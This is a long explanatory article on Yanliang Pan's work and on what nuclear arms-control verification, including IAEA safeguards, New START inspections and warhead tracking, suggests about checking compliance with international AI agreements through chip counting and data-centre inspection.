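# Yanliang Pan and the lessons of nuclear arms-control verification for AI agreements

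## Yanliang Pan's work and its bearing on AI agreements

Yanliang Pan is a research associate at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in Monterey, California, which studies how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Pan works on the Russian and Chinese nuclear industries, nuclear fuel supply and, more recently, the uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in the nuclear field. With 26 others, Pan also co-wrote an Oxford report of July 2025 on how states that sign an agreement about AI could check that the others keep to it. Some of the thinking on that problem draws on nuclear arms control, where governments have spent decades learning to check on rivals they do not trust.

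Such checking is usually called verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, define it as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. They call the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover, and the state or international body that judges that compliance the Verifier. In many agreements each side must be both at once.

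### What verification is for

States seldom want to accept limits that a rival doesn't. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating, yet each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Reliable detection makes cheating less attractive, because the Verifier can respond before the cheater benefits, and a state that expects to be caught has less reason to try. It also gives a compliant state a way to convince a suspicious neighbour that it is complying. Harack and colleagues have in mind an opponent that cryptographers call a "covert adversary", who obeys the rules only to the extent that breaking them might be detected.

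Arms-control verification has never required certainty. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. When US Secretary of State George Shultz testified on the treaty in 1988, he conceded that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". The case for the treaty was that its layers of procedures would together be sufficient.

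Most nuclear verification takes place under a few arrangements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. Its other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency inspects them using safeguards, which are measures to check whether civilian nuclear material is going into weapons. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases.

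Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals towards the end of the Cold War and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. The treaty also owed a great deal to Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy, so it is hard to say how much the new methods contributed. Harack and colleagues also mention two opposite extremes. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century, such as those of the Washington Naval Conference, needed no cooperative verification because governments thought it impossible to build a fleet in secret. States have so far failed to reach any robust agreement on cyberweapons, which they can develop and stockpile in secret.

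Rivals' ability to see clearly what each other is doing matters a great deal, then, but it is not enough. New START had detailed inspection rules and still expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending it. The NPT's review conference also ended in 2026 without a consensus document.

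### Pan and the US-China nuclear relationship

Besides doing research, Pan coordinates the center's dealings with Chinese counterparts on nonproliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Such talks, between experts who do not negotiate for their governments, are known as Track 2. In December 2025, for instance, CNS and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) brought American and Chinese experts together in Vienna. According to GCSP's *Chair's Summary U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), participants heard a briefing on China's new underground neutrino observatory, the largest in the world. Working reactors emit huge numbers of neutrinos, which pass through almost anything, so a detector could help confirm that a reactor has shut down. GCSP lists this as a possible field for joint work.

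Pan has also written the history of these contacts. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Yanliang Pan Articles* page, *Partners in Rivalry*, by Pan and Siegfried Hecker with contributions from William Potter, covers US-China cooperation in nuclear science, energy and governance. Hecker once directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Potter is the center's founding director. Pan and Hecker have also told much of this history separately, Pan (2026) in *The Foreign Service Journal*, a magazine for American diplomats, and Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.

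The exchange began with basic physics. In November 1972, nine months after President Nixon's visit to Beijing, the director of Beijing's Institute of Atomic Energy, Zhang Wenyu, came to the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center with orders from Premier Zhou Enlai to set up a Chinese programme in high-energy physics. People from the two weapons programmes soon met too, sometimes without knowing it. Hecker tells how Harold Agnew of Los Alamos shared a buffet dinner in Washington in January 1979 with a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang, who had led the experimental work on China's bomb. When Wang asked about his interests, Agnew answered "defense science".

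Another Chinese physicist, Yang Fujia, later arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including the test site at Lop Nur. Agnew was the first Western visitor there and took home pieces of rock core. Pan writes that the United States could then estimate the power of Chinese tests more precisely, because the Americans had learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels. In return, the Americans offered what they knew about accounting for fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and monitoring arms control agreements. In the 1990s, Hecker led the main programme of this kind, which was between the two countries' laboratories.

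Over the same decades, China reversed its position on nonproliferation. In 1964 Beijing dismissed the treaty banning nuclear tests above ground as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", and it went on to supply nuclear goods to countries outside IAEA safeguards. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, stopped the unsafeguarded transfers and entered the multilateral export control groups. Pan attributes much of this change to American inducement and training. Washington made trade in reactors conditional on these steps. When a Chinese company's unauthorised sale of ring magnets to Pakistan was discovered in 1996, Washington insisted on stronger export controls before American firms could do business.

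The arrangement broke down in 2018, when the United States heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing technology theft and the risk of military use. Export controls have since become a means of competition between the two countries. China now threatens to restrict rare earths through a control system that it set up in the 1990s under American pressure and with American help.

Hecker rejects the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. Pan makes a similar case for civil nuclear technology, though it is more open to dispute because the US Justice Department accused Chinese hackers of breaking into Westinghouse, the American reactor builder, while it was negotiating a legal transfer of technology. Hecker and Pan both have some stake in concluding that exchanges are worthwhile, since Hecker ran them and Pan now organises them. China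 also had its own reasons for wanting foreign trade and technology in those years, so it is hard to know how much difference American persuasion made. Pan recommends a cautious revival of exchanges, which could focus on technologies that are still far from the market and have limited military use. He does not extend the argument to AI agreements in the article.

### What Pan has written about AI

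Pan is one of seven authors of a December 2024 CNS paper on verifying nuclear warheads, and has also written about using machine learning to track nuclear and missile programmes through open sources. CNS lists the Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security among Pan's work, without specifying Pan's role. The principles came from a process that brought more than 100 experts to a conference in California.

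Outside the Oxford report, Pan's closest work to AI agreements is an article with Alice Saltini, a specialist in AI and nuclear weapons. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons does too little, because a person can trust a faulty system or have no time to question it. They want states to agree instead on a numerical limit on risk, such as a chance of accidental launch below one in 10 million per year. They propose that states estimate this risk the way nuclear regulators estimate the risk of a reactor accident, by multiplying the probabilities that each protection in a chain will fail.

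Saltini and Pan also say there is "no simple way to verify" promises of human control, and that detailed prescriptions would be very hard to verify for something as intangible as AI. Their own proposal has the same problem. A state would need to know a good deal about how a rival's command system works to confirm the rival's risk figure, and that is among the last things a nuclear power would reveal. Saltini and Pan accept that it may be impossible to quantify the risk with confidence, but think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little the existing pledges guarantee.

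CNS lists no solo study by Pan of how to verify an AI agreement. Other researchers have argued explicitly from nuclear treaties to AI treaties. An early example is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which reviews how verification worked, technically and politically, in three types of nuclear agreement and then considers the implications for AI.

Pan's authorship of the Oxford report is evidence of a contribution, perhaps a fairly substantial one. Every author supplied ideas or writing, and Pan is listed eighth, in approximately descending order of contribution. But authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in the report. As a nuclear specialist, Pan may well have worked on the nuclear comparisons, though that is only a guess, and the report's conclusions belong to its authors jointly.

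### The Oxford report

Harack and colleagues ask which international AI agreements states could verify, how they could do so, and what the political downsides would be. They cover military and civilian uses of AI, both in data centres and on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. They leave out agreements solely about beliefs or intentions, which give a Verifier nothing to observe, and agreements whose fulfilment is obvious to everyone, such as agreements to pay money.

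Their first finding is that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some would need only existing hardware, while others would need a large investment. If governments made a serious effort, they could be able to verify rules about the development and use of AI in data centres within a few years. The second finding is that detailed regulation of mobile devices in sensitive fields, especially weapons, faces both technical and political barriers. The third is that work done now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening. For example, states could start tracking AI chips and keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment so that a future inspection would expose less.

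The optimism about data centres depends on hardware. A rival can rarely observe what a computer is calculating, but developers need compute, the specialised chips on which they train and run AI models. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms. This partly answers Saltini and Pan's worry about an intangible technology. Building new verification features into the chips themselves would take years, and nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore put more hope in separate devices, attached for instance to a data centre's network, which might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. They add that the difficulty, cost and time of using the network-based scheme at scale remain open questions, so the estimate of months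 does not predict when a full system would be working.

They make four pessimistic assumptions, so that their proposals will hold up if conditions turn out badly:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a Verifier cannot watch only the biggest sites.
- Algorithms may improve fast, so that the same amount of compute yields much more capable AI.
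- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The last two involve what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the information that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. The visits to Lop Nur are a nuclear example, although Pan does not present them as one. The visits built a relationship through openness, but they also gave American analysts a better measure of Chinese bombs.

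The report sorts agreements into five families. Its judgements on examples from each are as follows.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
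| Pool resources | Joint work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" mean that the state handing over knowledge or chips must find the risk of misuse tolerable. Five more years would do little to ease these limits, because better monitoring cannot show what a recipient will do later. The largest change is in the rules for data centres, which go from "no" to "yes". This change accounts for most of the report's promise, but it also depends most on the condition of serious effort. The four assumptions are pessimistic about technology and secrecy, but the authors have to presuppose political will. Without it, they write, AI computations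 will remain largely unverifiable.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders, meeting in Lima, jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions".

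The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, had hoped the meeting could start three-way nuclear arms control with Russia. The results on AI were mostly verbal. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in "The AI arms race has a new front", President Trump spoke afterwards of a shared view that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, describing an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", found no such commitment in the written statements from the talks.

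Perry World House sees more room for cooperation where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in other parts of either field, and the Lima statement gives that view some support. But Saltini and Pan thought states had no simple way to verify commitments like a pledge of human control. The incident channel is a less demanding commitment. It resembles sharing knowledge about AI risks, which Harack and colleagues rate as already verifiable, provided that each government is willing to tell the other what went wrong.

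## Counting nuclear material and counting AI chips

The Oxford report's approach to regulating data centres depends on AI chips being physical objects that a state can declare and a Verifier can count. The IAEA has kept accounts of nuclear material for decades, so its methods are a natural starting point for a chip agreement. However, they work best on declared material, and Iraq nearly built a bomb with the help of undeclared sites.

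### Safeguards step by step

A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA sets out the procedure in its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The state sends the IAEA the design of each facility and reports on the nuclear material there. The design is used to mark out "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays.
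2. The operator records every receipt, shipment, gain and loss, so that the books show how much material should be present.
3. Periodically, often once a year, the operator measures what is actually there. Inspectors compare the records with the state's reports, count items, and weigh and sample material for themselves.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents.
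5. The operator, the state and the IAEA each compare the books with the measured stock and test whether measurement error could explain any gap.
6. The IAEA combines these results with everything else it knows about the country and draws a conclusion, which it reports every year.

The IAEA calls the gap between the books and the measured stock "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

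Receipts include plutonium that a reactor produces, and shipments include measured waste. A store that starts the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 110 kg. If the operator finds only 108 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for.

Whether 2 kg matters depends on how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The figures allow for material lost in processing.

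Inspectors also have to look often enough to catch a diversion in time. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished bomb components, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, pure plutonium compounds one to three weeks, plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three months to a year. The inspection goal for a facility therefore has a quantity component, which is to establish that no significant quantity has gone missing over the accounting period, and a timeliness component, which is to establish through periodic checks that nobody has removed one abruptly.

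### When the books cannot balance

At most reactors, the fuel consists of individually identifiable assemblies that inspectors can count, so the material unaccounted for should be zero. Material is harder to account for at plants that process powders and liquids, because some of it sticks in pipes and filters and every measurement carries some error. For a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% in the material balance.

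If a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate will catch a loss 95% of the time only if the loss is at least about 3.3 standard errors. Here that is roughly 260 kg, enough by the IAEA's measure for more than 30 bombs.

Operators can reduce the problem by closing the balance more often. The same plant would handle about 670 kg in a month, and 1% of that is less than one significant quantity. This helps against a sudden removal but less against a state that takes a little every month, because the errors of an instrument that is always off in the same direction add up over the year. A state could also falsify its records, put dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. For these reasons the IAEA has never relied on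 the balance alone and also uses seals, cameras and checks of the plant's design.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

None of this reveals a plant the inspectors don't know about. Baker recounts that the IAEA's system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The failure to detect Iraq's programme changed policy, because Iraq had come close to building a weapon while under inspection.

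In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a reform meant to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state with the protocol in force must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, its nuclear fuel cycle research and its exports of materials such as nuclear-grade graphite. Baker notes that the protocol also makes it politically much easier to start inspections of suspect sites.

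If a state has accepted the protocol and a full evaluation finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can conclude this only about declared material. In figures from early this decade, Hiroshima for Peace counted 72 countries that had received the full conclusion and 45 that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force.

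Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, but there have been few known attempts to cheat it, so the record is encouraging but limited. It also provides little evidence about the United States and China. For them and the other three recognised nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA's conclusion for 2024 covered only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A comprehensive count of AI chips would require more of the United States and China than nuclear safeguards ever have.

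### Chips as countable items

AI chips resemble fuel assemblies more than plutonium solution, because an inspector can count them and check their serial numbers. The material unaccounted for should therefore be zero. The danger is that some chips are never recorded.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so new chips could be tracked from the factory to a data centre under an agreement. Chips already sold are harder to find, but Scher and Thiergart think the small number of companies involved could help states locate "a significant fraction" of them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to report their chips and would check the reports against supply-chain records.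 The draft argues that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, counting the chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart did their work, describes these simple methods in its *Summary* of the paper. Outside servers could also estimate a chip's rough location by timing how long a signal took to reach it and return, but a well-equipped attacker could extract the secret key that identifies the chip and use it to fake the location. Owners could also move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, so the nuclear problems of borrowing and substitution would apply to chips too. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards,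 or less.

Harack and colleagues argue that even an incomplete count is useful because the supply of chips is finite. Suppose factories have made 10 million chips and inspectors have accounted for 9.9 million. A secret project can then have at most 100,000, and each additional chip inspectors find lowers that limit. The argument fails if a state is making chips in secret, because then the total is wrong. Harack and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that money and engineers committed to known factories are not available for hidden ones, so a Verifier could still roughly estimate what it might be missing.

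The total matters because absence is much harder to prove than presence. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. To prove that it has no secret data centre, it would need evidence about every place where one might be. Verifiers therefore start from declarations, which make a limited number of concrete claims, and search separately for omissions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) keeps this division for AI, treating undeclared work at known data centres and undeclared clusters of chips as separate problems with different tools. With a reliable chip total, verifiers can solve part of the second problem by subtracting the declared chips from the total to find how many are unaccounted for.

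### How many missing chips would matter

How complete the count has to be depends on how much a small hidden cluster could do. As an example calculated for this reference, suppose that 10,000 chips are missing from the count, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (about the speed of Nvidia's H100), and that they run at 40% of that speed on average. Together they would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

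Ten thousand such chips are a tiny part of the supply. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in a single quarter, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. The hidden cluster would have 0.5% of that computing power.

It could still be enough to train a leading model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. A secret project would also need good data, Anthropic's methods or equally good ones, and more computing for experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so having a cluster that can handle one final training run would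 not put a secret project on par with a leading company.

The more serious difficulty is that the compute needed keeps falling. If better algorithms make training six times as efficient within a year, the hidden cluster can get the same result in about 48 days instead of 290, or 1,700 chips can get it in 290 days. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", estimated a gain of about that size each year. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both trends continue, the share of a quarter's sales that a cheat must hide to reproduce a given model will shrink fifteenfold every year.

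The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little over time. A skilled designer can use somewhat less than a novice, but physics imposes a minimum, so 8 kg will be about as significant in 2040 as it is now. The compute needed for dangerous AI training falls as algorithms improve, so Baker recommends lowering any compute threshold to match. This keeps dangerous training subject to the rules, but it also extends them to more and more chips and more of their ordinary owners.

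*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), written by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and thought that Anthropic's strongest released models had probably taken more than 10^26 operations. Nesov's point is fair, but it mainly postpones the problem, because those models will also come to take less compute to reproduce. On current trends, a chip count can delay a secret project for some years, and for longer if the count starts early and misses few chips.

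The number of operations is also becoming a less reliable measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* attributes this to newer techniques such as distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Rules that count operations often omit these techniques.

### Scattered sites, copied models and civilian chips

Harack and colleagues assume that AI training is scattered across many sites, which is a good argument for tracking chips instead of buildings. MIRI warns that watching only large sites would encourage this scattering. Scattering chips doesn't change their total number, but it gives inspectors many more places to visit.

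Copying is a harder problem. Removing plutonium from a store leaves less of it there, but copying a model's weights (the numbers a developer sets during training, which determine how the model behaves) leaves the original in place. A material balance therefore cannot detect the loss, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a piece of data. Using the copy also costs much less than making the original did. Once a developer releases a large model's weights, other people can modify it for thousands of dollars on consumer hardware. Counting chips can therefore help limit who trains a powerful model, but it does little to limit who has one afterwards.

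Most AI chips also have ordinary owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably account for less than half of the world's AI compute. The line between AI chips and consumer chips is also unclear. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover those too or limit what they can do.

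Because chips have so many legitimate uses, a Verifier will often want to know what they are being used for as well as where they are. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all the chip-hours it uses and what it uses them for. They argue that robust auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be an achievement, but the accounts would again contain measurement error. At a company with a million chips, 6% of the chip-hours is equivalent to the use of 60,000 chips, six times as many as in the hidden cluster in the example above.

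### Whether the nuclear model fits

Much of the debate about copying the IAEA concerns whether the world needs a similar agency for AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, instead examined 24 of the IAEA's tools. For each tool, Krawec looked for an AI equivalent and judged how feasible it was technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could be ready.

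Krawec discusses three of the tools at length. An AI version of the IAEA's database of open sources rates high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's database automatically collects news, journal articles and social media posts, and analysts check the entries for their assigned countries. Voluntary reporting rates medium because AI companies already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to publish more. An itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the tool closest to material accountancy, rates low. Krawec regards the inventory as sound in concept but sees no body with the power to demand it, so the rating could change quickly if governments agreed to create one. The two easier tools could begin sooner, but neither would require a state to declare chips it wanted to hide.

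Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that the nuclear model does not fit at all. Counting and capping, they argue, suits weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. They would have the United States and its allies deny rivals chips, chip-making tools and cloud access through strict export controls. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing the argument about counting, from ideas that one of them had developed in conversation with it.)

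Nuclear safeguards have always dealt with a technology that has both civilian and military uses. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and the IAEA manages this by accounting for the material, without banning the industry. Baker lists checks on nationwide stocks of such dual-use items as a likely similarity between nuclear and AI treaties. An AI agreement could limit or track chips in the same way, without classifying every use of a model as good or bad.

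Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where chips go. As evidence that chips get past current controls, they cite the case of three men whom Singapore charged with fraud for allegedly disguising the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such cases are at least as damaging to export controls as to a treaty, because under a treaty the receiving state would have agreed to disclose its records.

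Parts of the objection still hold. Counting chips cannot make governments act on violations, and Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other powers knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and let it continue. A chip can also switch from permitted to forbidden work without leaving its rack. The IAEA faces a similar problem. An operator could secretly put extra uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium, so inspectors have to check how the plant is running as well as what is in it. In a data centre, inspectors would have to check calculations that the owner may badly want to keep secret.

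## On-site inspection and the protection of secrets

An inspector who visits a base to count missiles may also notice weak points in its defences. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this transparency-security tradeoff helps explain why arms control is so rare. Two rivals may both want to limit a weapon, but if inspections would give one of them an advantage in a later war, the other will refuse the deal.

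*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this argument to AI. The problem is worst when a state cannot learn enough from outside and when forbidden and permitted work go on in the same building. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who checks it may see trade secrets. A large AI data centre is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can be used for both permitted and forbidden work.

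Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. He feared they would expose how his security services worked and that foreign powers would use the knowledge to attack his regime. The fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. But outsiders can't easily tell this kind of obstruction from an attempt to hide weapons.

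The tradeoff is milder when the Verifier's spies already know the secrets, because an inspection then reveals little more. It would disappear if inspectors could check whether a state was complying without learning anything else. They have rarely been able to do this, so treaties have limited what they may see.

### What earlier treaties let inspectors see

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven.

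Suppose, for illustration, that 20 tremors a year looked suspicious, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three visits would catch at least one of the five tests about 60% of the time, and seven visits about 92%. Scientists could calculate such odds, but science could not settle which were good enough. Daley describes both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

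Opponents of the ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the most alarming ones. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that required intrusive inspection.

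The INF Treaty went much further. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024), the warhead study that Pan co-wrote, describes how inspectors continuously monitored the plant's exits. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through one gate, where inspectors could weigh and measure it and sometimes X-ray the load. They could tell the two missiles apart without dismantling either.

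The treaty gave inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites, so they could have missed a missile hidden elsewhere. Given such gaps, Shultz could hardly have promised complete verification when he testified in 1988, but the Senate still approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. According to Pomper and colleagues, American policy since the 1970s has been to seek a high probability of detecting a significant violation, because a system that could catch every small violation would be immensely hard to negotiate.

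New START combined declarations with a small number of inspections. Twice a year, each side told the other how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where they were based, and it reported changes in between. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones, such as storage sites and former bases.

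At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and the hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered. The inspectors could count the covered objects but not look underneath. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could confirm this with a radiation detector, but they could not use the detector to study a real warhead. They had no right to inspect missile factories or count the warheads in storage.

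Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia barred them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, which also ended its data exchange. Vladimir Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. Whatever his other motives, his complaint illustrates the tradeoff between verification and security. Since the treaty expired in February 2026, neither country has had a legal right to inspect the other's strategic forces.

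### Tracking warheads without looking at them

New START limited only deployed strategic warheads, leaving out stored warheads and all of Russia's shorter-range ones. Washington has long wanted to limit those too, because Russia has more shorter-range warheads than the United States. But warheads are small and mobile, look much alike, and cannot be tracked by satellite. Crews also replace their components over the years. Earlier treaties therefore focused on missiles and other delivery systems, which are easier to see.

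Pomper and colleagues try to get around this by monitoring everything that touches a warhead. Warheads live in what they call a closed system: crews keep them at certain guarded sites and move them by planned routes, using special trucks, railcars and lifting gear. American officials learned a lot about the Russian system while helping to secure it after the Cold War. The study proposes the following steps:

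1. Each side declares its warheads, the sites and routes they use, and the equipment that handles them. There would be at least 55 Russian sites and 15 American ones.
2. Each side uses its existing inventory records to compile a "passport" for every warhead, listing its moves, locations and components. It sends the other side only a coded fingerprint of the passport.
3. All warheads stay where they are for an agreed period while joint teams inspect the sites and fit sensors to vehicles, lifting gear and gates.
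4. Each later move adds a coded entry to the passport and leaves a record in the sensors. The sensors cannot transmit, and nobody from the other side reads them until at least 30 days after the move.
5. Each side can challenge the other to reveal chosen entries, then check them against the fingerprints and the sensor records.
6. Inspectors can make spot checks on parked vehicles and, within an agreed quota, visit suspicious sites that the other side has not declared.

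The fingerprint is a cryptographic commitment. A mathematical function turns the record, usually together with a random number, into a short string of characters. Nobody can recover the record from the string, and changing even one date would produce a different string. A state can therefore keep its records secret now and prove later that it has not rewritten them.

The study also proposes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that hidden data follow a rule without revealing the data. It could show, for example, that every journey matched the records of the trucks and gates involved. The two countries might run such checks at a joint data centre in a neutral country.

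The basic system protects bomb designs by never measuring a warhead. Even maintenance records are sensitive, because a full set could reveal how reliable the warheads are and how long they last, so each side would share only a sample. The 30-day delay keeps the other side from using the data to attack a convoy, but it would also delay the discovery of any violation.

Cost seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. Pomper and colleagues found a commercial route sensor for around $50, so sensors for 2,000 trucks would cost about $100,000. That figure excludes altering the vehicles and making the sensors resistant to tampering. Tamper resistance is the difficult part, and they found no current US arms-control research programme adapting such simple sensors for the purpose.

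### How someone could still cheat

A commitment proves only that a record has not changed since the state committed to it, so the study relies heavily on sensors and inspections to check that the record was true in the first place. Pomper and colleagues concede that no sensor is completely tamper-proof and that a country might move one or two hidden warheads without being noticed. They argue that so few would hardly matter at present stockpile sizes, and that larger schemes would be much riskier.

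They support this with a simple formula. If each secret move has a probability *x* of detection, the probability of catching at least one of *n* moves is:

1 − (1 − *x*)^*n*

If each move has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one passes 50% after 14 moves and 85% after 37. But the 5% is hypothetical, and the formula assumes that the moves are independent. They may not be, since a method that evades the sensors once may well evade them every time.

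In one of the study's scenarios, a country moves an undeclared warhead alongside a declared one throughout its life, so that the truck, the gate and the passport all record a normal journey. Pomper and colleagues say this would be complex but "not impossible" if inspectors had no equipment that could count individual warheads. Inspectors could use radiation detectors that can count them, but those are among the more intrusive options in the study, because the host may worry about what else they record.

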